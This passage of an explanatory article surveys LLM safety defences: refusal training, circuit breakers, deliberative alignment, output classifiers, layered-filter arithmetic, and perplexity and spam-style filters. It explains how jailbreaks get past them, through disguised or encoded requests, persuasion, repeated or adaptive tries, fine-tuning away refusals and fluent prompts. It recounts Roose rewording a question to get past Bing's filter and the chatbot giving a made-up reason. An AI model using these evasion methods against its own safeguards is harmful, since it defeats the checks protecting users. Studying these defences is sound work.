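where a is the original model's list of activations and a′ is the new model's. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original list for a harmful passage were (3, 4) and the new model still produced (3, 4), the penalty would be 1. If the new model produced (4, −3), the penalty would be 0, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. On harmless text the method does the opposite and penalises any distance between a and a′. Training starts with all the weight on the harmful text and ends with equal weight on both.

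A harmful answer should then break down into nonsense or a refusal even after it has started, which is where shallow safety training fails. When Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the opening of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded 84.9% of the time before the training and 3.3% after it. The average success rate across nine kinds of attack and plain harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Chat quality hardly changed, and the finished model needed no extra computation.

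A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate for an attack that requires direct access to the model's internal representation of the prompt. Zou and colleagues had already called that much access unrealistic, and Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over to realistic attacks. The result is still a reason to doubt the original figures, because tests overestimate a defence when the attacker does not adapt to it (*Revisiting JBShield*, 2026).

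### Reasoning over a written policy

In most safety training, the developer's written rules determine which answers earn a reward, but the model has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It places the relevant policy text in front of each prompt, has a model reason about the policy before answering, and then deletes the policy text from the saved example. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to recall the policy. A reward model that is given the policy then scores the answers in a final round of reinforcement learning.

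Training a model to reason about a request before answering could repair mismatched generalization. In an example that OpenAI published, o1 decoded a disguised request in its reasoning, recognised that the policy forbade it, and refused. A model that first works out what the user is asking may not need to have seen the same disguise in training.

OpenAI (2024) reported in the o1 system card that the model avoided unsafe answers on 92% of a difficult set of prompts, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, an earlier model that did not reason before answering. It also answered slightly more of the harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, 94% against 92.4%. A model can always become safer by refusing more, so improving on both measures is harder than improving on one. Mowshowitz cautioned in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks in these tests were designed for models without this training,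 and that new ones would target the reasoning.

Later work raises doubts about how much the reasoning contributes. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A linear probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted with 76% to 88% accuracy whether the model would eventually refuse, compared with 50% for guessing. The outcome seldom changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

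Ri and colleagues also compared each model with and without reasoning. For 70% to 97% of prompts, the usual outcome was the same either way. Where it differed, reasoning tended to make three of the models more compliant and gpt-oss-20b more likely to refuse. None of the four improved on harmful and harmless requests together.

Deciding early is reasonable for many requests, because they are obviously harmful or obviously harmless. The study is also consistent with OpenAI's results for o1, since training on a written policy could improve a model's first judgment even if the reasoning rarely overturns it. But in that case the model is deliberating much less than its written reasoning suggests, and it may misjudge an unfamiliar prompt as quickly as an older model would.

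### Combined attacks and ordinary persuasion

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b with human preferences, the instruction hierarchy and deliberative alignment. Shida and colleagues ran a small test on the model, with ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm. The attack success rate was 14.3% for a single class of attack and 71.4% for a combination. These figures equal one seventh and five sevenths, so the researchers seem to have scored whole categories, and one category more or less would move the rate by 14 points. The test is good evidence that this model's training did not cover the combination, but it does not reliably measure how often such attacks succeed. Larger models can also have high rates. In a test by Anthropic, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a version of Claude without filters.

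Some ordinary persuasive prompts can also weaken refusal. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven familiar principles of persuasion from social psychology on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using a type of chemistry request that the models often refuse. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone that did not use the principle. Across 126,000 conversations, the models complied 35.3% of the time with the control prompts and 51.3% of the time with the persuasive ones. Compliance rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant.

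The researchers deliberately chose requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, so the 35.3% does not measure how often these models comply with dangerous requests in general. Persuasion can change the response most in such borderline cases. The main finding is the 16-point difference, which may well be smaller for requests that the models almost always refuse.

In an earlier study of 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, the same researchers saw compliance rise from 33.4% to 72.1%. The newer models look more resistant, but part of the difference may be because the earlier study used a milder request. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, in *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, that he would be "surprised if the problem ever goes away completely".

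Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn human responses to social pressure from their training text, and that human feedback then reinforces those responses by rewarding polite, cooperative answers. This explanation is close to the idea of competing objectives. Training on more examples of strange formats would not help much, because the persuasive prompts are mostly plain English.

### Why a small failure rate is not enough

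An attacker can try again. If each try has probability p of success and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per try, 100 tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
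| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If training makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That is a real obstacle for someone typing into a chat window, but it may be only a small expense for someone who automates the attempts.

Real tries are seldom independent. Suppose a model has a 1% failure rate because it always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the other ninety-nine. Trying the same request 100 times would then still give only a 1% chance of success. The formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who changes method after seeing how the defence responds may have a better chance on the hundredth try than on the first, and if one success yields a universal jailbreak, later tries are nearly certain to work.

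Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to keep trying to make GPT-5-Mini and its retrained version break the rules set for them. For each combination of system and task type, the workers who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510.

| | GPT-5-Mini | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per task | 33 | 52 |
| Success rate per attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Tasks broken at least once | 36.2% | 11.7% |
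| Prediction if attempts were independent | about 39% | about 19% |

The prediction is rough because it uses rounded rates and average numbers of attempts. It is close for the original model but too high for the retrained one, probably because successful attempts clustered on a few tasks. Training clearly helped here, but although the retrained model resisted 99.6% of individual attempts, at least one attempt still succeeded on more than one task in nine.

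### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score, but nobody would use it. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one, and is the equivalent of a false positive in a filter.

Researchers measure over-refusal by asking harmless questions that sound dangerous and counting the share that the model refuses. The best-known set, XSTest, includes a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) averages the refusal rate over three such sets, and trains on pairs of harmful and harmless requests so that the model cannot rely on alarming words alone. In a test with images that OpenAI ran for the o1 system card, GPT-4o answered only 48% of the harmless requests, while the newer o1 answered 96%.

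An experiment by Guo and colleagues shows the trade-off, and that choosing a model by its safety score alone can mean choosing the worse one. Their training data included harmless requests that a model had rewritten to look forbidden, with a penalty for refusing them. When the researchers left these requests out, the safety score rose from 95.7% to 97.4%, but helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

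Small open-weight models can fare much worse. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two methods of safety training on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Both trained versions refused every direct harmful request, but they refused less reliably when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered pieces of text. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and 36.4% with the other. Ri and colleagues similarly found that the defences they examined mostly made models refuse more requests of all kinds.

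### Later fine-tuning can undo the repairs

Safety training changes a model's weights, and further training can change them again. Qi and colleagues needed only 100 harmful examples to remove most of Llama-2's refusals. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

Closed models are exposed too if the developer lets customers fine-tune them. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* mentions fine-tuning on harmful examples as a way around GPT-4o's restrictions. Developers also remove restrictions this way on purpose. For one test, Guo and colleagues started their automated attacker from a copy of GPT-5 fine-tuned to remove its guardrails. A developer that hosts the customised model can at least inspect the training data and test the result before anyone uses it.

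### The case for training

Safety training is still worthwhile despite these limits. A trained model can refuse without a second program reading each message, so refusal adds no computation at run time, apart from the extra text that a reasoning model writes. The training also remains in place when someone runs an open-weight model without a filter, as long as nobody trains it away.

A trained model can also use judgment on the many requests that have both innocent and harmful uses. It can answer the harmless part, leave out the dangerous detail and explain why, whereas a filter that can only allow or block has no good response. Guo and colleagues found that their retrained model handled such requests better when it had a written policy to follow.

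Newer models also tend to do better. On McCauley and colleagues' test, GPT 5.2 upheld the system message in 90.8% of conflicts with the user, and GPT 5.4 in 98.3%. But progress depends on what each developer chooses to train for. Kowal, Timm and colleagues found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme harmful views, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request without a jailbreak.

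Better training may make some other safeguards redundant. Guo and colleagues tried several simple additions, such as repeating the system's instructions after the user's message. Some helped the original GPT-5-Mini, but for the retrained version they brought little extra robustness and a larger loss of ability, and a few made it less robust. However, a second copy of the retrained model checking each answer did help against paid attackers who could adapt, reducing the share of tasks they broke from 11.7% to 7.1%.

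## Why developers put a separate filter between the model and the user

Guo and colleagues used a second copy of GPT-5-Mini as an output filter to check each answer. OpenAI had built filters for its models before it released ChatGPT, at first mainly to keep abusive and sexual text out of its own and its customers' products. Stopping jailbreaks became a stated purpose later. By mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were relying on filters to stop their models from helping people make biological weapons.

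### From content moderation to weapons

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described a classifier that OpenAI trained to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI could run it on users' messages and its models' answers. The researchers gave two reasons for wanting such a classifier. A company that provides a model wants assurance that it won't produce text the company's policies forbid, and some customers need tighter control because, for example, they work in education or worry about their brand.

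None of the classifier's categories covers computer crime or instructions for making a weapon. A jailbroken model could therefore give a calm technical answer about either without setting off the classifier.

In August 2022 OpenAI let developers building on its models use its content moderation classifier for free. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Inworld, a company that used the classifier to keep its virtual characters appropriate for their audiences. The classifier was a separate service that developers could choose to call, and OpenAI did not support using it on text from other companies' models.

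OpenAI itself ran the classifier in ChatGPT to back up the model's refusals. OpenAI called it an "external content filter" in the launch announcement and asked users to report harmful text it missed and harmless text it flagged.

Users of Bing's chat feature, which Microsoft launched in February 2023, could see an output filter at work. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) describes asking the chatbot what destructive acts it might imagine. A list began to appear on his screen, but a stock message replaced it before it was complete. This happened three times. After the first deletion, Roose reworded his question, and a similar list appeared and stayed. When he later asked why an answer had stopped, the chatbot replied that it had felt uncomfortable. The model probably had no information about what the filter had done and produced a plausible reply.

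Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023) explains that the company used filters because language models may produce harmful text, including text about self-harm, violence or illegal activity. It designed extra filters for the risks that chat added to search. Classifiers flagged search queries, chat prompts and generated answers, and the system could then withhold the answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary web search. According to Willison, Microsoft also introduced aggressive filters around 17 February, together with limits of 50 messages a day and five per conversation.

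Microsoft offered similar protection to companies that used OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* describes classifiers that sort violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm into four levels of severity. By default, the service blocks the upper two levels in both prompts and answers. An optional classifier looks for jailbreak attempts. *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* describes Microsoft's filtering technology as essential to releasing Bing chat and its Copilot assistants responsibly. It also stresses that customers can adjust the policy, since a gaming platform and a classroom need different rules about violent language.

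In December 2023, Meta released a filter that anyone could download. The filter, described in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), is a language model with 7 billion parameters that labels messages in a conversation as safe or unsafe. Meta was already advising companies that built on its Llama models to check all inputs and outputs, and it named jailbreaks as one reason. Inan and colleagues thought existing moderation services were poorly suited to this because the services judged a user's question and a model's answer in the same way, enforced a fixed policy, did not let customers fine-tune them, and ran on small models.

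Developers' concern then shifted to much rarer and more serious harms. In February 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* presented an input classifier and an output classifier, meant mainly to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. The company may release a model beyond that threshold only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and a jailbreak can defeat refusals if they are the only safeguard.

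In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections defined in its policy. These included classifiers that checked conversations in real time for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had passed the capability threshold that requires ASL-3, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. One monitor picked out conversations about biology, and a second, a reasoning model, judged whether the answer was safe to show.

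### A filter does not have to please the user

A chat model has to follow instructions but refuse some of them, and many jailbreaks exploit that conflict. A filter only has to label text. Llama Guard, for example, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, lists the categories it violates. Its training does not reward it for satisfying the person who wrote the message, and it labels a role-play prompt instead of playing the role.

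A separate filter gives incomplete protection when it is itself a language model. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard by training a model to follow instructions. It receives its policy and the conversation as one piece of text, so it could in principle follow a message in the conversation as if it were an instruction.

Developers also have to consider helpfulness when they set a filter's threshold. Anthropic reworked the first version of its classifiers because it blocked so many harmless questions that the company doubted it was practical to deploy. The problem is worst where harm is rare. Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in 0.017% of a sample of prompts to OpenAI's models. At that rate, a filter that wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless prompts would stop about twelve of them for every threat. Still, a separate filter lets the developer settle the trade-off between safety and helpfulness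 in advance, whereas in a chat model the user's prompt can shift it.

### An output filter reads the answer

A model can give a harmful answer to a harmless-looking question. Inan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks a safe question, how to buy a tiger in America, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo, which counts as criminal planning.

For one set of training data, Meta's testers labelled 13,997 prompts and an answer to each. They judged 7,228 of the prompts safe but only 6,550 of the answers, so at least 678 safe prompts had unsafe answers. An input filter that agreed with the testers on every prompt would have let all of those prompts through.

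Reading the answer also helps against jailbreaks that disguise the request. To answer, the model has to work out what the user wants, and its answer may then state the harmful content openly. Xin and colleagues disguised harmful requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 as programming tasks and ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on both the prompts and the answers. It flagged 5% of the prompts and 24% of the answers. Only 38% of the attempts drew a harmful answer, so if every flagged answer was harmful, the classifier may have caught as many as 63% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard flagged 56% of the disguised prompts and 61% of the answers, so the advantage of reading the answer depends on how much the filter can already detect from the request.

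A user can also ask for an encoded answer, as Wei and colleagues did. An output filter that can't decode the answer may miss harmful content, just as an input filter may miss an encoded request. It may also miss an answer that looks harmless without the question.

### Changing the filter without retraining the model

Retraining a chat model for robustness can make it slightly worse in ordinary use, as happened with GPT-5-Mini. A developer can replace a filter without changing the chat model.

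OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a replacement for the API's earlier classifier. The new classifier, built on GPT-4o, could also read images, covered more kinds of harm, and was more accurate, especially in languages other than English.

Some changes don't require training a new filter. Llama Guard reads a list of forbidden categories each time it runs, so a company can change the categories by editing text. To make the model apply the list it is given instead of a memorised policy, Inan and colleagues removed categories from the list in some training examples and labelled an example "safe" if it violated only the removed categories. Anthropic's classifiers learn from written rules about allowed and forbidden content, and Anthropic says it can quickly adapt these rules when someone finds a new attack.

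Quick updates help only if the developer notices the attack. A hosted filter can help the developer notice, because it leaves a record of flagged messages. Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigating them, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness. Each update still needs testing. OpenAI's new classifier scored messages on a different scale from the old one, so a customer that had chosen its own threshold would have had to check whether that threshold was still suitable.

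### A filter can work when refusals fail

Fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmful examples can remove most of its refusals, but it does not change a filter that runs as a separate program. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can therefore run the same filter on every customised version.

Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, is useful for testing filters because it resists jailbreaks poorly. When Xin and colleagues attacked it with prompts that another language model had written and refined, 94% of the attempts drew harmful answers. Given both the prompt and the answer to check, OpenAI's classifier flagged 82% of the attempts and Llama Guard flagged 91%.

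Anthropic reports similar evidence from an automated test of a stronger model. The test used 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including some designed by Anthropic to get past classifiers. Anthropic says that adding input and output classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The prompts were fixed in advance, so the test does not measure how well the system would resist people who adapt their prompts to it.

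### What two layers add up to

Suppose 10% of attacks get past a model's refusals and 5% would get past the filter. If the two fail independently, the share that gets past both is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Out of 1,000 attacks, the model answers 100, and the filter misses 5 of those. The calculation assumes that the filter is no more likely to miss an attack that has fooled the model than any other attack. Without that assumption, the formula is

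P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter fails, given that the model has failed)

In the worst case, the 50 attacks in 1,000 that could pass the filter are all among the 100 that the model answers. The filter then misses half of the attacks the model answers, so it reduces the attack success rate from 10% to 5%. If the two layers failed independently, the rate would be 0.5%.

The difference between a 0.5% and a 5% success rate per try is large for someone who can keep trying. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 39% at the lower rate and 99.4% at the higher one.

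One prompt can defeat both the model's refusal training and the filter if it uses something neither handles well, such as a rare language or an unusual format. The training data for both may lack such prompts, especially if one company built both layers from similar examples. Attackers who can see the results also keep only the prompts that get past both.

A mixture of easy and hard attacks is enough to produce this effect. Take 900 crude attacks and 100 well-disguised ones, with these invented chances of success:

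| | Crude attacks (900) | Disguised attacks (100) | All attacks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the model | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| Pass the filter | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Pass both | 0.02% | 34% | 3.4% |

Within each group, the model and the filter fail independently. Over all 1,000 attacks, however, 3.4% get past both, almost seven times the 0.5% obtained by multiplying their average failure rates. A developer who tests mostly on crude attacks will measure low average failure rates for each layer and greatly overestimate the protection they provide together.

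Measurements of real filters show the same pattern. Xin and colleagues recorded how often a classifier missed the prompt, the answer, and both. These figures concern two filters and not a model and a filter, but the arithmetic is the same. The results for Mistral-7B are the easiest to interpret, because nearly all the attacks in the table drew harmful answers and the output filter therefore had something to catch. The "if independent" column multiplies the two before it:

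| Filter | Class of attack | Prompts missed | Answers missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier | Prompts found by computer search | 51% | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| OpenAI's classifier | Prompts another model refined | 27% | 22% | 6% | 18% |
| Llama Guard | Prompts found by computer search | 33% | 19% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama Guard | Prompts another model refined | 13% | 24% | 3% | 9% |

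The observed figure is higher in every row, and about three times as high in two of them. The same classifier checked both the prompt and the answer here, so two differently built filters might overlap less, while a second copy of the chat model might overlap more. When Guo and colleagues added such a copy, the share of tasks that paid attackers broke fell by only about two fifths.

The most useful number for a developer is therefore how often the filter misses attacks that beat the model. In Anthropic's test, the classifiers missed roughly one in twenty of these, assuming the 4.4% of attempts that beat the full system were among the 86% that beat Claude alone.

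### Where to put the check

A prompt is complete when it arrives, so an input filter can read all of it before the model starts answering. If the filter blocks the prompt, the developer also saves the cost of generating an answer. But if a disguised request gets past an input filter used alone, no other filter checks the model's answer.

A developer who uses an output filter has to decide when to show the answer. Holding it back until the filter has checked the whole text prevents partial leaks, but the user has to wait while the model writes. Most chat services stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them. A streaming service can check the text in blocks and release each one after it passes, or show the words immediately and check them afterward.

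Suppose a model writes a 600-token answer at 60 tokens a second, and everything after the first 200 tokens is harmful. A check takes 0.2 seconds. When the filter checks a stream, it does so after every 60 tokens and flags the answer once it has read at least 60 harmful ones. All these figures are invented:

| Placement | Wait before the first words | Harmful tokens the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter only, which misses the request | 0.2 seconds | 400 |
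| Output filter, whole answer held back | 10.2 seconds | 0 |
| Output filter, text released in checked blocks | 1.2 seconds | 40 |
| Output filter, text shown at once | almost none | 112 |

If the service holds each block of text until the filter has checked it, the filter has seen only 40 harmful tokens at its fourth check and lets them through. It flags the answer at the fifth check, and the user never sees the fifth block. If the service instead shows text as the model writes it, the user has already seen the fifth block when the filter flags the answer, plus the 12 tokens the model writes during the check.

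By default, Azure checks answers in blocks before releasing them. In May 2023, 中秋 陆 complained in *problem with streaming chat api* that answers from Azure did not stream as smoothly as those from OpenAI's own service. Another user suggested that the content filter might be the cause.

Microsoft later added an asynchronous mode, which shows text immediately while the filter checks it after a delay. Microsoft warned that small sections of text get less real-time vetting in this mode, and at first planned to offer it only to customers approved for modified filters. The filter's results can arrive in steps of up to about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 English words.

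The harm from a partial leak depends on the content. A single sentence encouraging self-harm can do damage, but the first sentences of a long technical procedure are often general, so cutting it off there may withhold nearly everything useful. Stopping a streamed answer midway therefore makes more sense for weapons instructions than for abuse. Deleting the text afterwards, as Bing did, adds little protection, since Roose had read enough of the deleted lists to describe them in a newspaper.

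When the filter is wrong, cutting off an answer partway is also more annoying than refusing at the start. The user sees a useful answer disappear, and a customer who pays by the token may still be charged for it.

Many systems check both the prompt and the answer, which takes extra computing. Anthropic's two classifiers increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7% in the version tested in February 2025. The input classifier can stop openly harmful requests early, and the output classifier can catch some of the answers to disguised ones.

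### Filters protect only the service that runs them

All these placements depend on the developer controlling the computer that runs the model. Users of ChatGPT or Claude send their messages to the company's servers and can't remove a filter that runs there. On Azure, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the filter covers all models that the service sells directly, except for prompts and answers that audio models process. Microsoft's *Content filtering* explains that the default severity thresholds apply unless customers change them.

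Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer and decides which other programs to run with it. The Llama Guard filter is a separate download. A company building a product on Llama has good reasons to use the filter, but a person who wants harmful answers can leave it out.

Claude is a closed model, but a thief who copied its weights could run it without the classifiers that Anthropic uses on its own servers. The ASL-3 protections therefore also included stronger security against the theft of model weights.

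## Keyword lists, pattern rules and spam-style filters

A filter separate from the chat model can block only what it detects, and the simplest filters detect particular words or unusual-looking text. Programmers developed most of these methods for email and online comments long before chatbots existed. The filters are fast, use little computing power and work well against spam, but they do much worse against a person trying to get a forbidden answer from a chat model.

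### Word lists and patterns

A word-list filter converts a message to lower case, splits it into words and looks each one up in a list. If it finds a match, it blocks the message, deletes the word or sends the message to a human moderator. A more flexible version uses regular expressions, short formulas that each describe a whole family of strings. For example, the expression

fre+ (money|cash)

matches the letters "fr", then one or more e's, a space, and either "money" or "cash". It catches "free cash" and "freeeee money" without a separate entry for each spelling.

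In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reported that a single rule, looking for the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his genuine email. He spent about six months writing such rules. The last few percent of the spam proved very hard to catch, and each time he made the rules stricter, they flagged more genuine email.

Those error rates would be a much bigger problem for a chatbot, where harmful messages are rare. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, a rule as accurate as the "click" rule would block 15 harmless messages for every harmful one it caught.

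Some false positives occur because a filter finds a forbidden word inside a longer, harmless one. In April 1996 the profanity filter of the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the town's name contains an obscene word. Programmers call this kind of mistake the Scunthorpe problem. A filter that matches only whole words avoids it, but misses a forbidden word that someone has joined to another.

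Whole-word matching doesn't help when a harmless message contains the forbidden word. A nurse asking about the largest safe dose of a painkiller uses much the same vocabulary as someone planning a poisoning, and a news report about a massacre may contain more violent words than a threat. *Paul Graham provides stunning answer to spam e-mails* (Livingston, 2002) describes a filter that halted the computer at the word "bomb", supposedly to keep children from learning to make one. It also stopped students researching the Unabomber, who killed people with mail bombs.

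Word lists also miss harmful text that uses other words. According to *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022), political activists in China have avoided keyword censorship on the social network Weibo by using words that sound like the censored ones. Chatbot users have more options, because the model may be able to interpret languages and encodings that the list does not cover. A list of English words would have matched nothing in the encoded requests that Wei and colleagues sent to GPT-4. A developer can add each disguise to the list after seeing it, but a longer list also matches more innocent text and still misses harmful requests that contain no suspicious words.

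### Flagging improbable text

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is and flags text that is too unpredictable, so it needs no list of words. Researchers tried this in 2023 against jailbreaks that use nonsense strings found by computer search.

For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] )

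where each p is the probability that the language model gave to the token that actually came next. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the perplexity of "This film is good" as 137, of "This film is bad" as 237, and of "This film is goodd" as 1,045, all measured with OpenAI's old model GPT-2. One typing error raised the number far more than reversing the meaning did.

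Because perplexity is based on an average, a long ordinary prompt can hide a short stretch of nonsense. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with an average −log p of 3, followed by 20 nonsense tokens with an average of 8. The average for the whole prompt is (80 × 3 + 20 × 8)/100 = 4, which gives a perplexity of about 55. A windowed filter calculates the perplexity of each short stretch, and would get about 2,981 for the nonsense.

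Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions with five small open-weight chat models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a standard collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter let all of those requests through and left the chat model to refuse them. When the requests had nonsense strings attached, the plain filter caught all of them on four models and 99% on the fifth, and the windowed filter caught all of them on every model.

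The plain filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, depending on which model calculated the probabilities. Jain and colleagues concluded that blocking about one harmless request in ten "would be untenable".

Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and searches for strings with low perplexity. The search program could not keep perplexity low and still jailbreak the model well. By the time a fifth of its strings passed the windowed filter, they worked hardly better than the plain request. Researchers would expect a worse result, because attackers usually defeat similar defences for image classifiers. But the result depends on the search programs of 2023, and Jain and colleagues left open whether better ones would succeed.

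In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) looked more closely at the false positives. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 machine-made attack prompts, 79 human-written jailbreaks and about 175,000 harmless prompts. Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially single words and short phrases that contained computer code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English.

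The harmless prompts with very high perplexity were mostly short, whereas the attacks were long because each contained a complete request plus an added string. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. It scored 94.2% on a combined measure that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms, compared with 87.2% for the best simple threshold. It flagged 355 of the 369 machine-generated prompts in the test (96.2%), and 10 of the 14 it missed were leftover placeholders that the researchers did not count as real attacks. It flagged none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

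People write jailbreaks in ordinary sentences, and a role-play prompt can be as predictable as any other story. Perplexity depends on a request's wording, not its purpose. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that Google tested a perplexity filter on emails containing instructions meant to hijack its Gemini models. The filter worked extremely well against nonsense but poorly against readable text. On one of the datasets in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), perplexity separated fluent malicious passages from clean ones hardly better than chance.

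Some machine-made attacks are fluent too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined 21 examples of one such attack and found that it raised the average perplexity in only 9. Perplexity varied so much among ordinary texts that any threshold would have either missed many attacks or flagged many ordinary texts. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), fluent jailbreaks have attracted more attention because so many defences filter out improbable text.

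### Graham's spam filter

Graham eventually gave up writing rules and had a program learn from examples which words to look for. He collected about 4,000 spam emails and 4,000 genuine ones, and the program counted how often each word appeared in each collection. If a word appears b times in B spam emails and g times in G genuine ones, its spam probability is

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Graham doubled each word's count in genuine mail, to protect that mail from being filtered, and kept every word's spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99. A word that appears 200 times in 4,000 spam emails and 10 times in 4,000 genuine ones, doubled to 20, gets 0.05/(0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91. The program ignores words that are too rare to judge and gives new words a probability of 0.4.

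When a new email arrives, the filter picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = p₁p₂…pₙ / [p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]

If P is above 0.9, the filter treats the email as spam. The formula for P is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, with two simplifications. It starts from even odds that an email is spam, and it treats each word as independent of the others. Filters of this kind are called naive Bayes because of the second simplification.

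Take an email with two telling words, one at 0.99 and one at 0.95. The formula gives

(0.99 × 0.95) / (0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05) = 0.9405/0.9410, or about 99.9%

Now suppose the spammer adds four words that are common in the recipient's genuine mail, each with a probability of 0.1. The top of the fraction becomes 0.9405 × 0.1⁴, and the other term becomes 0.0005 × 0.9⁴. P falls to about 22%, and the email reaches the inbox. The change is easier to follow in odds. The two telling words make the odds of spam 1,881 to 1, and every added word divides those odds by nine:

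| Innocent words added | Odds of spam | P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,881 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 209 to 1 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 23 to 1 | 95.9% |
| 3 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.29 to 1 | 22% |

Innocent words can help spam get past the filter, because it counts words that suggest an email is legitimate as well as words that suggest it is spam. This is also why it so rarely blocks legitimate email. A friend's email that mentions sex once will usually contain enough ordinary words to get through. One spam email passed Graham's filter by luck because it was full of programming terms that often appeared in his own mail.

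Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam emails in 1,000 and blocked no genuine ones. He trained and tested it on his own mail, and argued that every user should have a personal filter. The name of the programming language Lisp worked almost like a password for him, since many of his genuine emails mentioned it and no spam did. A spammer writing to a million people can't tailor the message to each recipient's vocabulary.

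Retraining also helps a filter catch words that spammers misspell to avoid a list. The misspelling soon gets a higher spam probability than the correct spelling, because it almost never appears in genuine mail. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham improved the filter by counting a word separately depending on where it appeared. The first version had given "free" a spam probability of 76% in both the subject line and the body, while the new one gave it 98% in the subject line and 65% in the body.

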